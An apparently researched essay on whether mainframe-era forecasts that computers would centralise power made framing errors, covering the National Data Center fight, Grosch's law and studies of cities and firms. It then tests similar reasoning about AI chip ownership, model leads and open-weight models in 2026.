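# Framing errors in mainframe-era forecasts of centralised power, and whether forecasts about AI repeat them

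## What did mainframe-era forecasters expect, and what is a framing error?

Between the late 1950s and the mid-1980s, many people who wrote about computers expected them to centralise power. Some thought that head offices would take decisions back from their divisions, some that a handful of companies would sell computing to everybody else, and some that the government would soon hold a file on every citizen. Computers did spread through business and government, but power did not always go to the institutions these writers had considered. Their mistakes still matter because people now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), predicting that a few companies, governments or individuals will gain great power by controlling the most capable systems.

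### The machines

A mainframe was a large central computer, usually with its own room and staff, that kept the records of a company or government department. Martin Greenberger, a management professor at MIT, wrote in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964) that the United States probably had more than twenty thousand computers of all kinds. Ten years earlier, when General Electric took delivery of a UNIVAC for business use in Louisville, computers had been used almost entirely for scientific calculation.

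Running a mainframe took an organisation. The historian Thomas Haigh writes that the fast memory of the most powerful 1950s machines could hold only a simple program, some totals and the one record being processed. A payroll therefore needed perhaps ten or twenty separate passes, one of which might only subtract union dues from wages calculated in an earlier pass. Programmers fitted each program so closely to the hardware that adding a tape drive could mean redesigning it, and experienced programmers were scarce and expensive. Greenberger reported that the insurer Equitable Life was planning to link 114 typewriter terminals to one computer at its head office, for about $12 million over five years. No household and few small firms could consider a system on that scale.

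Time-sharing was meant to get around the expense by switching one computer among many users at remote terminals, so that each could work as if they had the machine to themselves. Early experiments showed that this was possible, but that supervising the users' programs and moving them around memory could raise the real cost to several times the naive estimate. The idea of the computer utility grew out of time-sharing. Companies would sell computing from large shared machines, as electricity companies sell current from power stations, and customers would need only a terminal and a telephone line. A data bank was a large store of records that a computer could read and search.

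### Three kinds of forecast

The best-known forecast about companies came from Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, two professors at the University of Chicago's business school, in their 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article "Management in the 1980s". As Haigh summarises it, they expected computers, together with mathematical decision methods and simulation, to automate the decisions of middle managers, most of whom would then disappear. The top of the firm would grow as it added researchers and programmers, until the organisation looked like a football balanced on a pyramid. This reasoning assumes that head office delegates decisions only because it cannot cope with them, so a machine that can cope removes the reason for delegating. Many people disagreed. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, listed Leavitt and Whisler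 among those who predicted centralisation, within a literature that by then held "a full spectrum of arguments".

Greenberger's forecast was about the computing industry, and he based it on costs. Computation can't be stored, so a utility would have to own enough machinery for its busiest hour. It could rent existing communication lines instead of laying its own, which weakened the case for a monopoly. But it would also need an enormous supervisory program, and it would be wasteful for several firms each to write one. Greenberger thought this might be enough to justify a regulated monopoly. If private companies ran the business instead, it would probably be "dominated by one or two firms of giant proportions". He also noted limits to the comparison with electricity, including that current is uniform and flows one way, whereas a computer user directs the work while it is under way.

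Writers on privacy worried about the state. The journalist and social critic Vance Packard, author of *The Naked Society*, told a House subcommittee in July 1966 that a central government database would create a "suffocating sense of surveillance". Jennifer Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, also quotes his warning about letting so much power rest with the people who push the computer buttons. The law professor Arthur Miller (1967), in *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*, took the alarm to readers of *The Atlantic*: a central computer, unable to forget anything, might become the heart of a government surveillance system. Alan Westin, another scholar of privacy, imagined the year 1975 in some detail. In the passage that Gizmodo reproduces, every American has four master files, for education, employment, finances and citizenship,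 the last a single dossier shared by federal, state and local government. (A dossier is a collection of records from several sources about one named person.)

### The National Data Center

Packard and Miller were both responding to an actual proposal. Economists wanted the raw data behind federal statistics, and magnetic tape had made it practical to keep and share. One reel held the contents of more than 100,000 punchcards, according to *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976), a thesis that draws on interviews with several people involved.

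A Social Science Research Council committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles spent about three years asking agencies what data they held. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts that the committee's April 1965 report found over 600 major data sets in 20 agencies, on roughly 100 million punchcards and 30,000 computer tapes. By Yorsz's ratio, the cards would have fitted on about a thousand reels. Researchers often could not find out what data existed, and agencies sometimes destroyed raw data when they had finished with it. The committee asked the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that coordinated federal statistics, to set up a center that would preserve the data and supply researchers with totals and results that did not identify anyone.

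The Bureau hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to review the plan. He supported a center in late 1965, though he cared more about making files compatible than about gathering tapes in one place. He identified a core of about 9,000 tapes that could be assembled quickly for about $260,000. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a background paper from the Library of Congress, lists 5,300 of them as coming from the Internal Revenue Service. Dunn later explained that he had wanted to save the tapes until someone could decide which were worth keeping. Critics saw them as the first part of something much larger, which was a reasonable reading of a plan that began with tax records.

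A Senate subcommittee questioned Dunn in June 1966. The decisive hearings came in late July, before the House Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy and its chairman, Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat. The economists thought of statistical records as material for tables and correlations. Names were dropped in the process, and by long custom nobody used such records against the people in them. The economists took this so much for granted that their reports hardly discussed privacy. Gallagher and most of his witnesses were thinking of dossiers, and Kraus writes that the proposers could not explain to them how the center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers.

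However, Gallagher had a better argument, which did not depend on confusing the two. He accepted that nobody intended to build dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" as the years went by and officials pressed for more information on individuals. The proposers could not answer this worry by describing their intentions, or even their current rules. Their best replies were that the Census Bureau had a long record of keeping information confidential, and that a central office might in some cases protect files better than careless agencies did. Both points had some force, but Congress could not infer from either what a later government would do.

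The press was almost unanimously opposed. *The New York Times* invoked an "Orwellian nightmare", *The Wall Street Journal* wanted Congress to kill the Budget Bureau's "incipient octopus", and a New Jersey paper ran the headline "A Giant Peeping Tom". In a 1966 article excerpted in The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, the journalist Anthony Prisendorf argued that centralising the files would remove bureaucracy, which was perhaps the best protection privacy had. Letters came in from around the country, including one from a nun to her representative about the "Computer dossier data bank". Dunn told colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off", and later called his own thin treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight".

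A third study was already under way. Ruggles wanted more centralisation than Dunn did, and by Yorsz's account he persuaded the Budget director to appoint a task force under Carl Kaysen, an economist he knew to be sympathetic. Ruggles also served on it. In October 1966 the task force recommended creating a National Data Center alongside the Census Bureau, with a new Director of the Federal Statistical System in charge of both. An annex on privacy left the main safeguards to Congress. Gallagher thought the report superficial. Kaysen replied in print the following year that the dangers were so unlikely that the gains in public policy outweighed them. In Congress, only the Joint Economic Committee supported the center.

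In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored the technical means of protecting privacy. Yorsz dates the real end to the autumn of 1966, when the hearings and publicity had scared off the few officials who cared about the idea. The Vietnam War then absorbed the government's energy, and the administration elected in 1968 disliked centralisation on principle. Formally, though, Congress had asked for a delay and better safeguards without prohibiting anything.

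### Wrong pictures, wrong dates and wrong numbers

A framing error is a mistake in how a forecaster pictures the subject, which leads them to look for the wrong actor, mechanism or form. One way to test for it is to correct every date and figure in the forecast, then ask whether someone who trusted it would be watching the right thing. If not, the forecast has a framing error.

A framing error is different from a wrong date, a wrong quantity or a bad value judgement. If middle managers had vanished in 2010 for exactly the reasons Leavitt and Whisler gave, only the date of their forecast would have been wrong. Westin wrote that one reel of tape, using a new laser memory, could hold about twenty typed pages on every person in the country. If the true figure had been two pages, his picture of 1975 would still have held. Greenberger conceded that joining computer-run markets to computer-regulated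 credit might sound "more than a bit Orwellian", but he thought the potential for good enormous. A reader may think that a bad value judgement and still agree with him about what the system would do. Someone who expected surveillance to arrive as one government computer, saw the National Data Center fail, and concluded that the danger had passed would have made a framing error, because changing a date or quantity would not correct their reasoning.

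The distinction is not always this clear. Greenberger's picture of the industry depended on the cost of computing, and a large enough change in that cost would change the picture too.

Six errors of this kind recur in discussions of computers and power:

- The architecture inference is to conclude who will hold power from how computing hardware is arranged or owned.
- The central-file image shows surveillance as one computer with a complete file on every person, which leaves out record linkage, the joining of records about the same person from separate files.
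- Some forecasters overlook voluntary disclosure, meaning personal data that people give without legal compulsion, usually for a service, a price or convenience.
- The settlement assumption treats a law, a ban or a shelved project as a lasting resolution of the conflict behind it.
- The works-as-designed assumption is to forecast a system's effects as though its data were accurate and its decisions correct.
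- People also mistake a premature forecast, one with the right mechanism and too early a date, for a wrong one.

Forecasters can commit any of the first five. Mistaking early for wrong is mostly a fault in those who judge forecasts afterwards.

Testing present-day forecasts for the same errors requires a few more terms. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that the developer or others can adapt it to many uses. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that others can run and modify it. AI power concentration is a large shift of economic, political or military power to a few people or institutions because of AI. Compute now sits in large data centres and customers reach it over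 a network, roughly as Greenberger imagined in the 1960s, but this similarity does not show that people are making the same mistakes about AI as they made about mainframes.

### The danger of hindsight

Readers who know how things turned out can easily find both errors and prophecy in an old forecast. Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) called Miller's article "eerily prescient" because he warned about a central computer. But Miller's article opens with computer systems linked by television, satellites and lasers, which is a different and arguably better picture. Evidence for a framing error therefore has to come from the whole of what a writer wrote. Omissions need particular care, because a writer may have been answering a narrow question. For example, a 1966 witness whom Congress had asked about government files did not make an error by leaving out shops.

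Several writers of the period avoided one or more of the six framing errors. Gallagher's list of the threats from a data center began with errors in the data and distortions from malfunctioning equipment, so he did not assume that the system would work as designed. Greenberger saw that a utility could earn money twice from one purchase, by handling the payment and then by selling the record of it. Paul Armer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, testified to the Senate about everyday payments in *Privacy Aspects of the Cashless and Checkless Society* (1968). Paul Baran, a network engineer also at RAND, warned the House hearings that someone might interconnect many separate systems. In *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967), Baran looked beyond hardware and traced part of the large companies' advantage to a legal rule that let many users pool their traffic on an expensive circuit only if they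 all belonged to a single company.

Leavitt revisited his forecast within a decade. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written around 1966, he and Klahr wrote that information seemed to be centralising. They conceded that the centralisation of decisions was "not so apparent", though they also pointed out that it was not yet 1986.

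## Did centralised computers centralise power in organisations?

Leavitt and Klahr had noticed by 1966 that information could centralise while decisions stayed where they were. Many forecasts of the time did not allow for this. The architecture inference moves from centralised machines to centralised power in three steps. The first is that large computers calculate more cheaply than small ones, so an organisation will do its computing on a few large machines. The second is that the people who run those machines will control the information in them. The third is that this control will give them power over everyone who needs the information. In the 1960s, figures supported the claim about cost, while the claims about information and power rested mostly on common sense.

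John Leslie King studied computing in organisations at the University of California, Irvine. In *Centralized vs. Decentralized Computing* (King, 1984), he separated control (who decides) from location (where the equipment and staff are) and function (which department has the responsibility). The architecture inference can fail because it uses the computer's location as a sign of who has control. A bank might keep its only computer at head office, under the accounts department, and still let branch managers decide who gets a loan.

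### Grosch's law

The claim about cost was known as Grosch's law, after Herbert Grosch, who worked with some of the earliest computers. In its usual form, the law is that computing power rises with the square of cost. If one unit of money buys a machine with one unit of power, four units of money buy either a single machine with sixteen units of power or four small machines with four units between them. An organisation that let each of its four departments buy a small computer would therefore get a quarter of the power it could have had from one shared machine.

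In a 1953 paper, which Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reproduces, Grosch wrote about the price of a multiplication. It cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a big machine did a million an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent. He concluded that calculating ten times as cheaply required a machine a hundred times as fast. This is equivalent to the usual form of his rule, since if the cost per calculation falls with the square root of speed, a machine a hundred times as fast costs only ten times as much.

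The evidence for Grosch's law was never very good. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting his "paltry points" on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. They included log tables, desk calculators and punched-card machines, and the costs of the one-off computers were wild guesses. Kenneth Knight later analysed computers from 1944 to 1967 and got a figure close to Grosch's, but he assumed the same rate of improvement in every year. Shape of Code points out that when each year is fitted separately, the results are not close to the law. Grosch also admitted that manufacturers had used his line to set their prices, which made the law partly self-fulfilling. If so, some of the advantage of large machines came from pricing decisions that a competitor could undo.

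Buyers had to pay those prices whatever the reason for them, and until the late 1970s nearly everyone who wrote about the question agreed that centralising computers saved money. Then minicomputers became cheap enough for a department to buy, and manufacturers began mass-producing microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip. Researchers tested Grosch's law again in the 1980s. *Grosch's law re-revisited* reported that it seemed to hold among computers of the same class but not between classes. A buyer comparing two mainframes might still get better value from the larger one, but could not conclude that a mainframe would be better value than a roomful of microcomputers. *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns instead, meaning that a given budget buys the same computing power whether it is spent on one large machine or several small ones. *Computer hardware performance*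 found no economies of scale among mainframes and large minicomputers between 1981 and 1985, which is hard to reconcile with the law holding within each class. The public data are too sparse to settle that disagreement. The argument from Grosch's law to centralised computing required the law to hold across the whole range of machines, and none of these studies supports that.

Grosch did not change his mind. He wrote that a desktop machine might cost $5,000 but would soon run out of numbers to crunch, and that the bill would be surprisingly large once the owner had added disks, memory, printers and software. He had a point, and King similarly argued that processors were only part of the cost of computing. However, this supports the case for central machines only if disks, software and staff are also cheaper in bulk.

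### Leavitt and Whisler without the hardware

Leavitt and Whisler's forecast starts from the daily work of middle managers, who collected reports from below, summarised them for the people above, and turned general instructions into specific ones. The forecast does not depend on Grosch's law, which makes it a better argument than the architecture inference and harder to refute.

Mathematical methods could turn a recurring judgement, such as how much stock to hold, into a rule. Whoever wrote the rule then made the real decision, and Leavitt and Whisler expected these people to be near the top of the organisation. This reasoning would still have held with a small computer in every branch, since head office could have sent the same rule to each one.

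Leavitt and Whisler's argument depends on the assumption that head office delegates only what it cannot cope with. Zannetos and Sertel agreed that this is sometimes right, and that computers will centralise decisions when the relationships managers have to keep track of are known but too complicated to trace. If nobody understands the relationships, a faster computer at head office won't help, and the local unit will have to keep using its judgement. Zannetos and Sertel also listed other reasons to delegate. A local unit may need to act before head office could reply, to learn by experiment, or to be insulated from troubles elsewhere in the firm. People may also work better when they have some discretion. Leavitt and Whisler's argument is therefore strong only for decisions that managers delegated because they lacked processing capacity.

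Early fieldwork did not settle how many decisions were of each kind. Whisler later studied companies that had installed computers and said the change was "always in the direction of centralization". John Dearden looked at profit centres, the divisions that firms judge on their own profits, and expected no significant change in how much top management delegated. Jay Forrester expected decentralisation, but mainly because of social pressures and what he thought people would want from their work.

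Part of the problem was that these writers were measuring different things. Charles Myers, for instance, treated senior managers' design of the new computerised controls as evidence of centralisation. Zannetos and Sertel replied that senior managers had always designed the accounting controls too, and had always made the decision to decentralise, so on Myers's definition no organisation could count as decentralised. They proposed asking instead how much judgement a unit has left once its parent has set its objectives, but they had not yet tried this on an actual firm.

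The forecast about middle managers was easier to check, and for a long time it looked plainly wrong. Thirty years after a *Harvard Business Review* article declared middle management obsolete, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, a chapter in *The Frontiers of Management*, reported that middle management in many companies had grown three or four times faster than sales. But by the 1990s nearly all of the thousand largest American firms said they had downsized since the early 1980s, and many people blamed computers for the layoffs.

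In *Middle Management Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer tried to explain the conflicting findings by asking who controlled decisions in general and who controlled computing. In firms where both were centralised, senior managers tended to use computers to replace middle managers. In firms where both were dispersed, middle managers used computers to make themselves more valuable, and their numbers stayed steady or grew. Even in the centralised firms, cuts usually happened only after an outside shock, such as a large loss of revenue. The effect Leavitt and Whisler described was therefore real, but it occurred mostly in firms where senior managers already held most of the power.

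### The Irvine studies of American cities

In 1976, King's colleagues at Irvine carried out the most careful test of whether computers shift power, studying the governments of 42 American cities with more than 50,000 people. All of them used computers, but the researchers picked them to differ in how much computing they did and how they organised it. Six investigators spent an average of about three person-weeks on each city, interviewing officials, reading archives and handing out questionnaires. They then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or left unchanged the influence of each kind of official.

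Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, used these ratings to compare five hypotheses about who would gain.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain influence | What the ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | City managers and other top administrators | Managers gained in about 27% of cities |
| Technocratic | Planners trained in computer analysis | Planners gained in about 27% of cities |
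| Old-style politics | Elected mayors and councils | Mayors gained in 19%; councils gained in 5% and lost in 20% |
| Pluralist | Several groups together | Most groups gained somewhere, but one official's gains did not go with another's |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already ran the city | Mayors gained in strong-mayor cities, managers in cities run by a manager |

Computing was not neutral, since it had changed the influence of at least one official in about 80% of the cities, but no one kind of official gained influence in all of them. Officials did not gain influence together as the pluralist hypothesis predicted, although it had looked best at first because cities where one kind of official used computers heavily were usually cities where the others did too. Because the officials who gained influence differed from city to city, Kraemer and Dutton looked at how each city was governed. Computing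 tended to add to the influence of whoever was already in charge. In the larger cities, where planners and departments had more independence to begin with, influence moved towards them and away from the top manager.

The shifts were also small, largely because officials made little use of the machines. Forecasters who reason that information is power have to assume that somebody will read it, but any given kind of official made general use of data banks in only about 10% of the cities, and used them only in exceptional cases in about half. In about half the cities, managers did make general use of systems that tracked spending, staff and workloads.

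One weakness of these findings is that the investigators visited at one point in time and had to reconstruct changes that had taken years. Another is that they knew how each city was governed when they judged who had gained, which could have biased the ratings towards reinforcement. Kraemer and Dutton used "reinforcement" to mean that computing accentuates existing inequalities of influence, which implies that power would become more concentrated in a city where one person already dominates.

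Westin, who had imagined the four master files of 1975, found a similar pattern when he later did case studies of computing in federal, state and local agencies. Kraemer and Dutton quote his conclusion that computers had been a factor in "consolidating rather than in redistributing governmental power". He found no sign that information specialists were displacing the traditional managers. Erik Hoffman reached a comparable view of the Soviet Union, where he expected the party leadership to use computers to pursue the goals it already had. Politics also shaped the computer systems themselves. American cities had fragmented systems, while German and Scandinavian local governments had integrated ones, in keeping with how each country was run.

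*Computing and Public Organizations* (Kraemer and Dedrick, 1997) describes a later Irvine survey of 1,846 computer users in 46 cities, some of whom relied on a central computing unit and others on one in their own department. The two groups rated the quality of their service almost identically. People had argued about that choice for twenty years on grounds of efficiency and service, so the researchers suspected that the dispute was really about power inside the organisation. This gives the architecture inference some indirect support, because officials evidently thought that control of the machines was worth fighting over. The other Irvine results suggest that they overestimated how much power it would give them.

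Joey George and King reviewed the research in 1991, and Kraemer and Dedrick draw on that review to conclude that computing in itself neither centralises nor decentralises organisations. An organisation's circumstances matter much more than the technology, which can serve either arrangement. Rice (1991), in *Organic organizations and centralized units*, traced the older view to the doubtful assumptions that technology causes its effects independently and that the same machine will have the same effects everywhere.

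Reinforcement also has exceptions. Judith Innes studied environmental impact assessments and development grants in the 1980s and found that officials seldom used the required data directly in their decisions. But the requirement to gather the data gave citizens and other newcomers evidence to use in their arguments, and let them into debates they would otherwise have had little influence on. Kraemer and Dedrick thought this cast doubt on their earlier conclusions, at least where people outside the organisation can see the data.

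### Cheaper answers and cheaper questions

The finding that the effect depends on the organisation may partly come from treating all computing as one thing. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) distinguish technology that makes it easier to find something out from technology that makes it easier to ask someone else. They expect the two to have opposite effects on how centralised decisions are.

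In their model a worker meets many kinds of problem, some common and some rare. The worker learns to solve the commonest ones, up to a point *z*, and takes the rest to a manager. Learning costs *a* for each unit of *z*, and every question takes up an amount *h* of the manager's time. If *F*(*z*) is the share of problems the worker can solve and *m* is the cost of a manager, the firm wants to keep this sum as low as possible:

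*az* + *hm*(1 − *F*(*z*))

It does so by choosing *z* so that *f*(*z*) = *a*/(*hm*), where *f*(*z*) is the frequency of the last problem worth learning. Since problems get rarer as *z* rises, the worker has more to decide when learning gets easier and less when asking questions gets easier.

An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. If *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), with *z* running from 0 to 1, and *a* = 0.1, *h* = 0.2 and *m* = 1, the worker learns three quarters of the range and passes about 6% of problems upwards. If the cost of asking halves, the worker learns only half the range and passes up 25%. If the cost of learning halves instead, the worker learns seven eighths of the range and passes up less than 2%. The same reasoning applies to a plant manager and a corporate head office.

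Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers then matched the answers to records of each firm's software. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks, machines and finance. Production workers had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing software. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with an intranet, a private network linking a company's sites.

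This finding counts against the architecture inference. Enterprise resource planning, which centralises a company's data about as much as possible, was associated with more decentralised decisions, while intranets, which connect scattered machines, were associated with more centralised ones. The finding also suggests that Leavitt and Whisler were wrong to assume that easier access to information would mainly help the people at the top. It can equally help a plant manager make decisions without asking superiors.

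The association could arise because firms that already delegate prefer certain software. To address this, the researchers also compared firms by their distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of these planning systems began, and by how much national telecoms rules raised the price of intranets. Their results became stronger. Firms near Walldorf may still delegate more for reasons unrelated to the software, and the study covered only manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees, but this is better evidence than anyone had in the 1960s.

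### The same mistake in reverse

When small computers spread, many people reversed the architecture inference and reasoned that if mainframes had concentrated power, personal computers would disperse it. Albert and Hahnel, in *Looking Forward*, a book about more democratic ways to run an economy, noted that people were already talking about computers decentralising decisions, and that millions of computer owners were learning skills that would demystify the technology. The internet raised similar hopes because no message on it has to pass through a central clearinghouse. In a passage that KRAB Archive reproduces, Alexander Galloway calls its protocols "the enemy of bureaucracy, of rigid hierarchy, and of centralization". This is a reasonable description of how computers on the network exchange data, but we can infer very little from it about how many customers a single company on the network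 can collect.

The optimists were partly right. Kraemer and Dedrick cite research showing that people wrote more freely to their superiors by email, because differences in rank were less visible. But the evidence supported neither the optimists' general forecast nor the earlier one about mainframes. Most organisations kept a central computing unit, and by the mid-1990s some were centralising control again because their departments had bought so many incompatible machines. Employers also used the new computers to monitor staff, which did not improve relations between employers and staff.

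The hardware did not stay dispersed either. In *A. Michael Noll on (De-)Centralization*, the engineer Noll (2025) recalls that early time-sharing failed because one machine did not have enough computing power for all its terminals, and that millions of small computers replaced it. Now the cloud has centralised storage again, and he complains that people seem to be forced to use it. The files someone works on from a personal laptop may sit in a company's data centre, which an observer looking only at the machines on people's desks would miss. *Centralization Momentum* describes corporate computing as alternating between central and local arrangements. If power closely followed architecture, authority inside organisations should have alternated with it, but the studies of cities and firms found no such regular pattern.

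### What hardware is evidence of

A defender of the inference could accept all of this and still say that architecture matters because it makes some arrangements easier or harder to achieve. When the only affordable computer filled a room, a department that wanted its own faced what King called an uphill battle. Kraemer and Dedrick report that control over computing often follows the equipment and staff. And if Bloom and colleagues are right, particular technologies move decisions in a predictable direction on average, which we would not expect if reinforcement were the whole explanation.

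This reply is correct against anyone who takes the Irvine studies to mean that technology makes no difference, but it supports only a weaker inference. A forecaster who learns that computing is becoming concentrated should think concentrated power somewhat more likely, and should then find out whether users can switch suppliers, who else can see the data, and who sets the rules for decisions. Even this shift should be modest, because King observed that organisations with centralised control tend to choose centralised computing, so when the two occur together, the power may well have come first.

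The case against the inference is limited because nearly all of this research compares people inside one organisation, such as mayors with managers or plants with head offices. Kraemer and Dutton said they had not studied whether city governments gained influence over the public. They noted that a computer that sends out utility bills does not change the balance of power between the mayor and the city manager, but may change it between the city and the people who get the bills. Similarly, studies of who gains power inside a company that owns a large computer cannot show whether the company gains power over companies that do not own one, which is closer to what people now fear from the owners of AI chips and models.

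## What does control of AI chips and models say about who holds power?

A common argument that AI will give one company or government power over everybody else starts from hardware. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so they can train the best models. Whoever has the best models will keep the lead and so earn most of the profit. A company with that much money, selling something everybody needs, will be able to direct governments.

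Chip ownership can be measured. The rest of the argument is four inferences, each of which relies on the one before it. Even if every inference is plausible, there may be little reason to believe the conclusion. If each has a 70% chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

The four inferences probably aren't independent, though. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will soon speed up AI research so much that the leader pulls away from everyone else. Suppose also that each inference has a 95% chance of being right if that happens and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four are right rises to about 43%. Dependence can also lower that chance. Governments would have more reason to take control of a company with a commanding lead, so a lasting lead might make the inference about governments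 less likely to hold. If we know nothing about how the inferences depend on each other, the combined probability could be anywhere from zero to 70%. The safest method is to estimate the probability of each inference assuming the earlier ones hold, and then multiply these estimates.

The result is only the probability that power becomes concentrated by this route. A government might gain a great deal of power from AI without owning many chips, so a low probability is not evidence that power will stay dispersed.

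### Owning chips and training models

The claim that ownership of AI compute is concentrated is right. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Google alone holds about 25%, three quarters of it on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other four companies average 11 or 12% each. These figures rely on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and peak speed is an imperfect guide to what a chip can do, but no likely correction would be large enough to remove the concentration.

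Owning chips is much weaker evidence that a company trains the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for a model's general ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it was released on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, then roughly tied with it. Neither company owns most of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI laboratories, but these appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

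The owners of AI chips also rent them to customers, and Google and Meta use theirs to decide which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to developing or running the most advanced models. The number of chips a company owns is therefore only a loose upper limit on the computing power it puts into having the best model.

A defender of the inference could make the better claim that access to compute matters, whoever owns it. A developer needs an enormous amount of compute, and the company that rents it out could raise the price or refuse to renew the contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning more of their chips, which suggests that they take this risk seriously. However, each already rents from more than one supplier, and those suppliers compete. An owner's power over a developer depends on how easily the developer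 could get compute elsewhere, which a table of chip ownership does not show.

### How long a lead lasts

The lead on the index changed hands repeatedly during 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was ahead on software engineering. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind at 166. Fable 5.2 and the near tie in November came next. Epoch changed its scoring method during this period, which moved strong models' scores by about a point on average, so a difference of one or two points between these reports means little.

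The index is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have lagged by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, compared with three months and about 7 points in an earlier measurement. The gap is larger for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a similar range, four to seven months, from a British government institute. Semafor described the gap as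 closing, while Epoch's general measure had widened slightly. A change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, and nothing in these figures suggests that the best closed models are out of reach.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how it is used. It makes little difference to a customer who needs help drafting letters, but it might be decisive for someone looking for flaws in other people's software, if nobody else can find them yet. That advantage soon expires. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a sealed test environment. The model studied security fixes that the developers had published but that had not yet reached users, and worked out how to exploit the flaws. It succeeded each time without human help, for about $1,000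 per version.

This is good evidence that no company had a long lead over its competitors' public models in 2026, but weaker evidence about later years. If AI makes AI research much faster, a four-month lead will represent more progress, and the leading developer may be able to use its better model to extend that lead. Bogaart and colleagues accept that this could happen, though they point out that Fable 5.2's unusually high score is only one data point. The index also covers only the models that Epoch can test, so it cannot rule out a much better one inside a laboratory.

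### Fewer chips, similar models

China offers a harder test of whether model quality follows hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and estimated how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in each building. Their estimate was about 113,000 working chips, with the same capacity as 81,000 H100s.

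That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be roughly 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. One site is a poor measure of a country, but the national shares are also far apart, with 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China.

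Chinese models are much closer than this. GLM 5.3 was the best open-weight model in Epoch's cybersecurity comparison, six to seven months behind the leaders. The compute added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a fourteenfold increase takes nearly three years. If model quality depended only on data centre size, we might expect a lag of years. The comparison is rough because it applies a worldwide growth rate to the sizes of two sites, but it suggests that something other than hardware is keeping Chinese developers close.

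One possible explanation is that a training run may need far less compute than the largest site contains. Another is that later developers can learn from what others have already tried. Or Chinese companies may have more compute than the figures indicate, since they can rent chips abroad and Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates. In that case, hardware would matter as much as ever, but the estimates of it would be too low.

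Working with fewer and slower chips does have drawbacks. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the Chinese company DeepSeek in training a new model. At that time, DeepSeek still used Western hardware to run most of its models for users. But Chinese developers have continued to invest in domestic chips. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of them. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai has finished a site of that size containing only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on.

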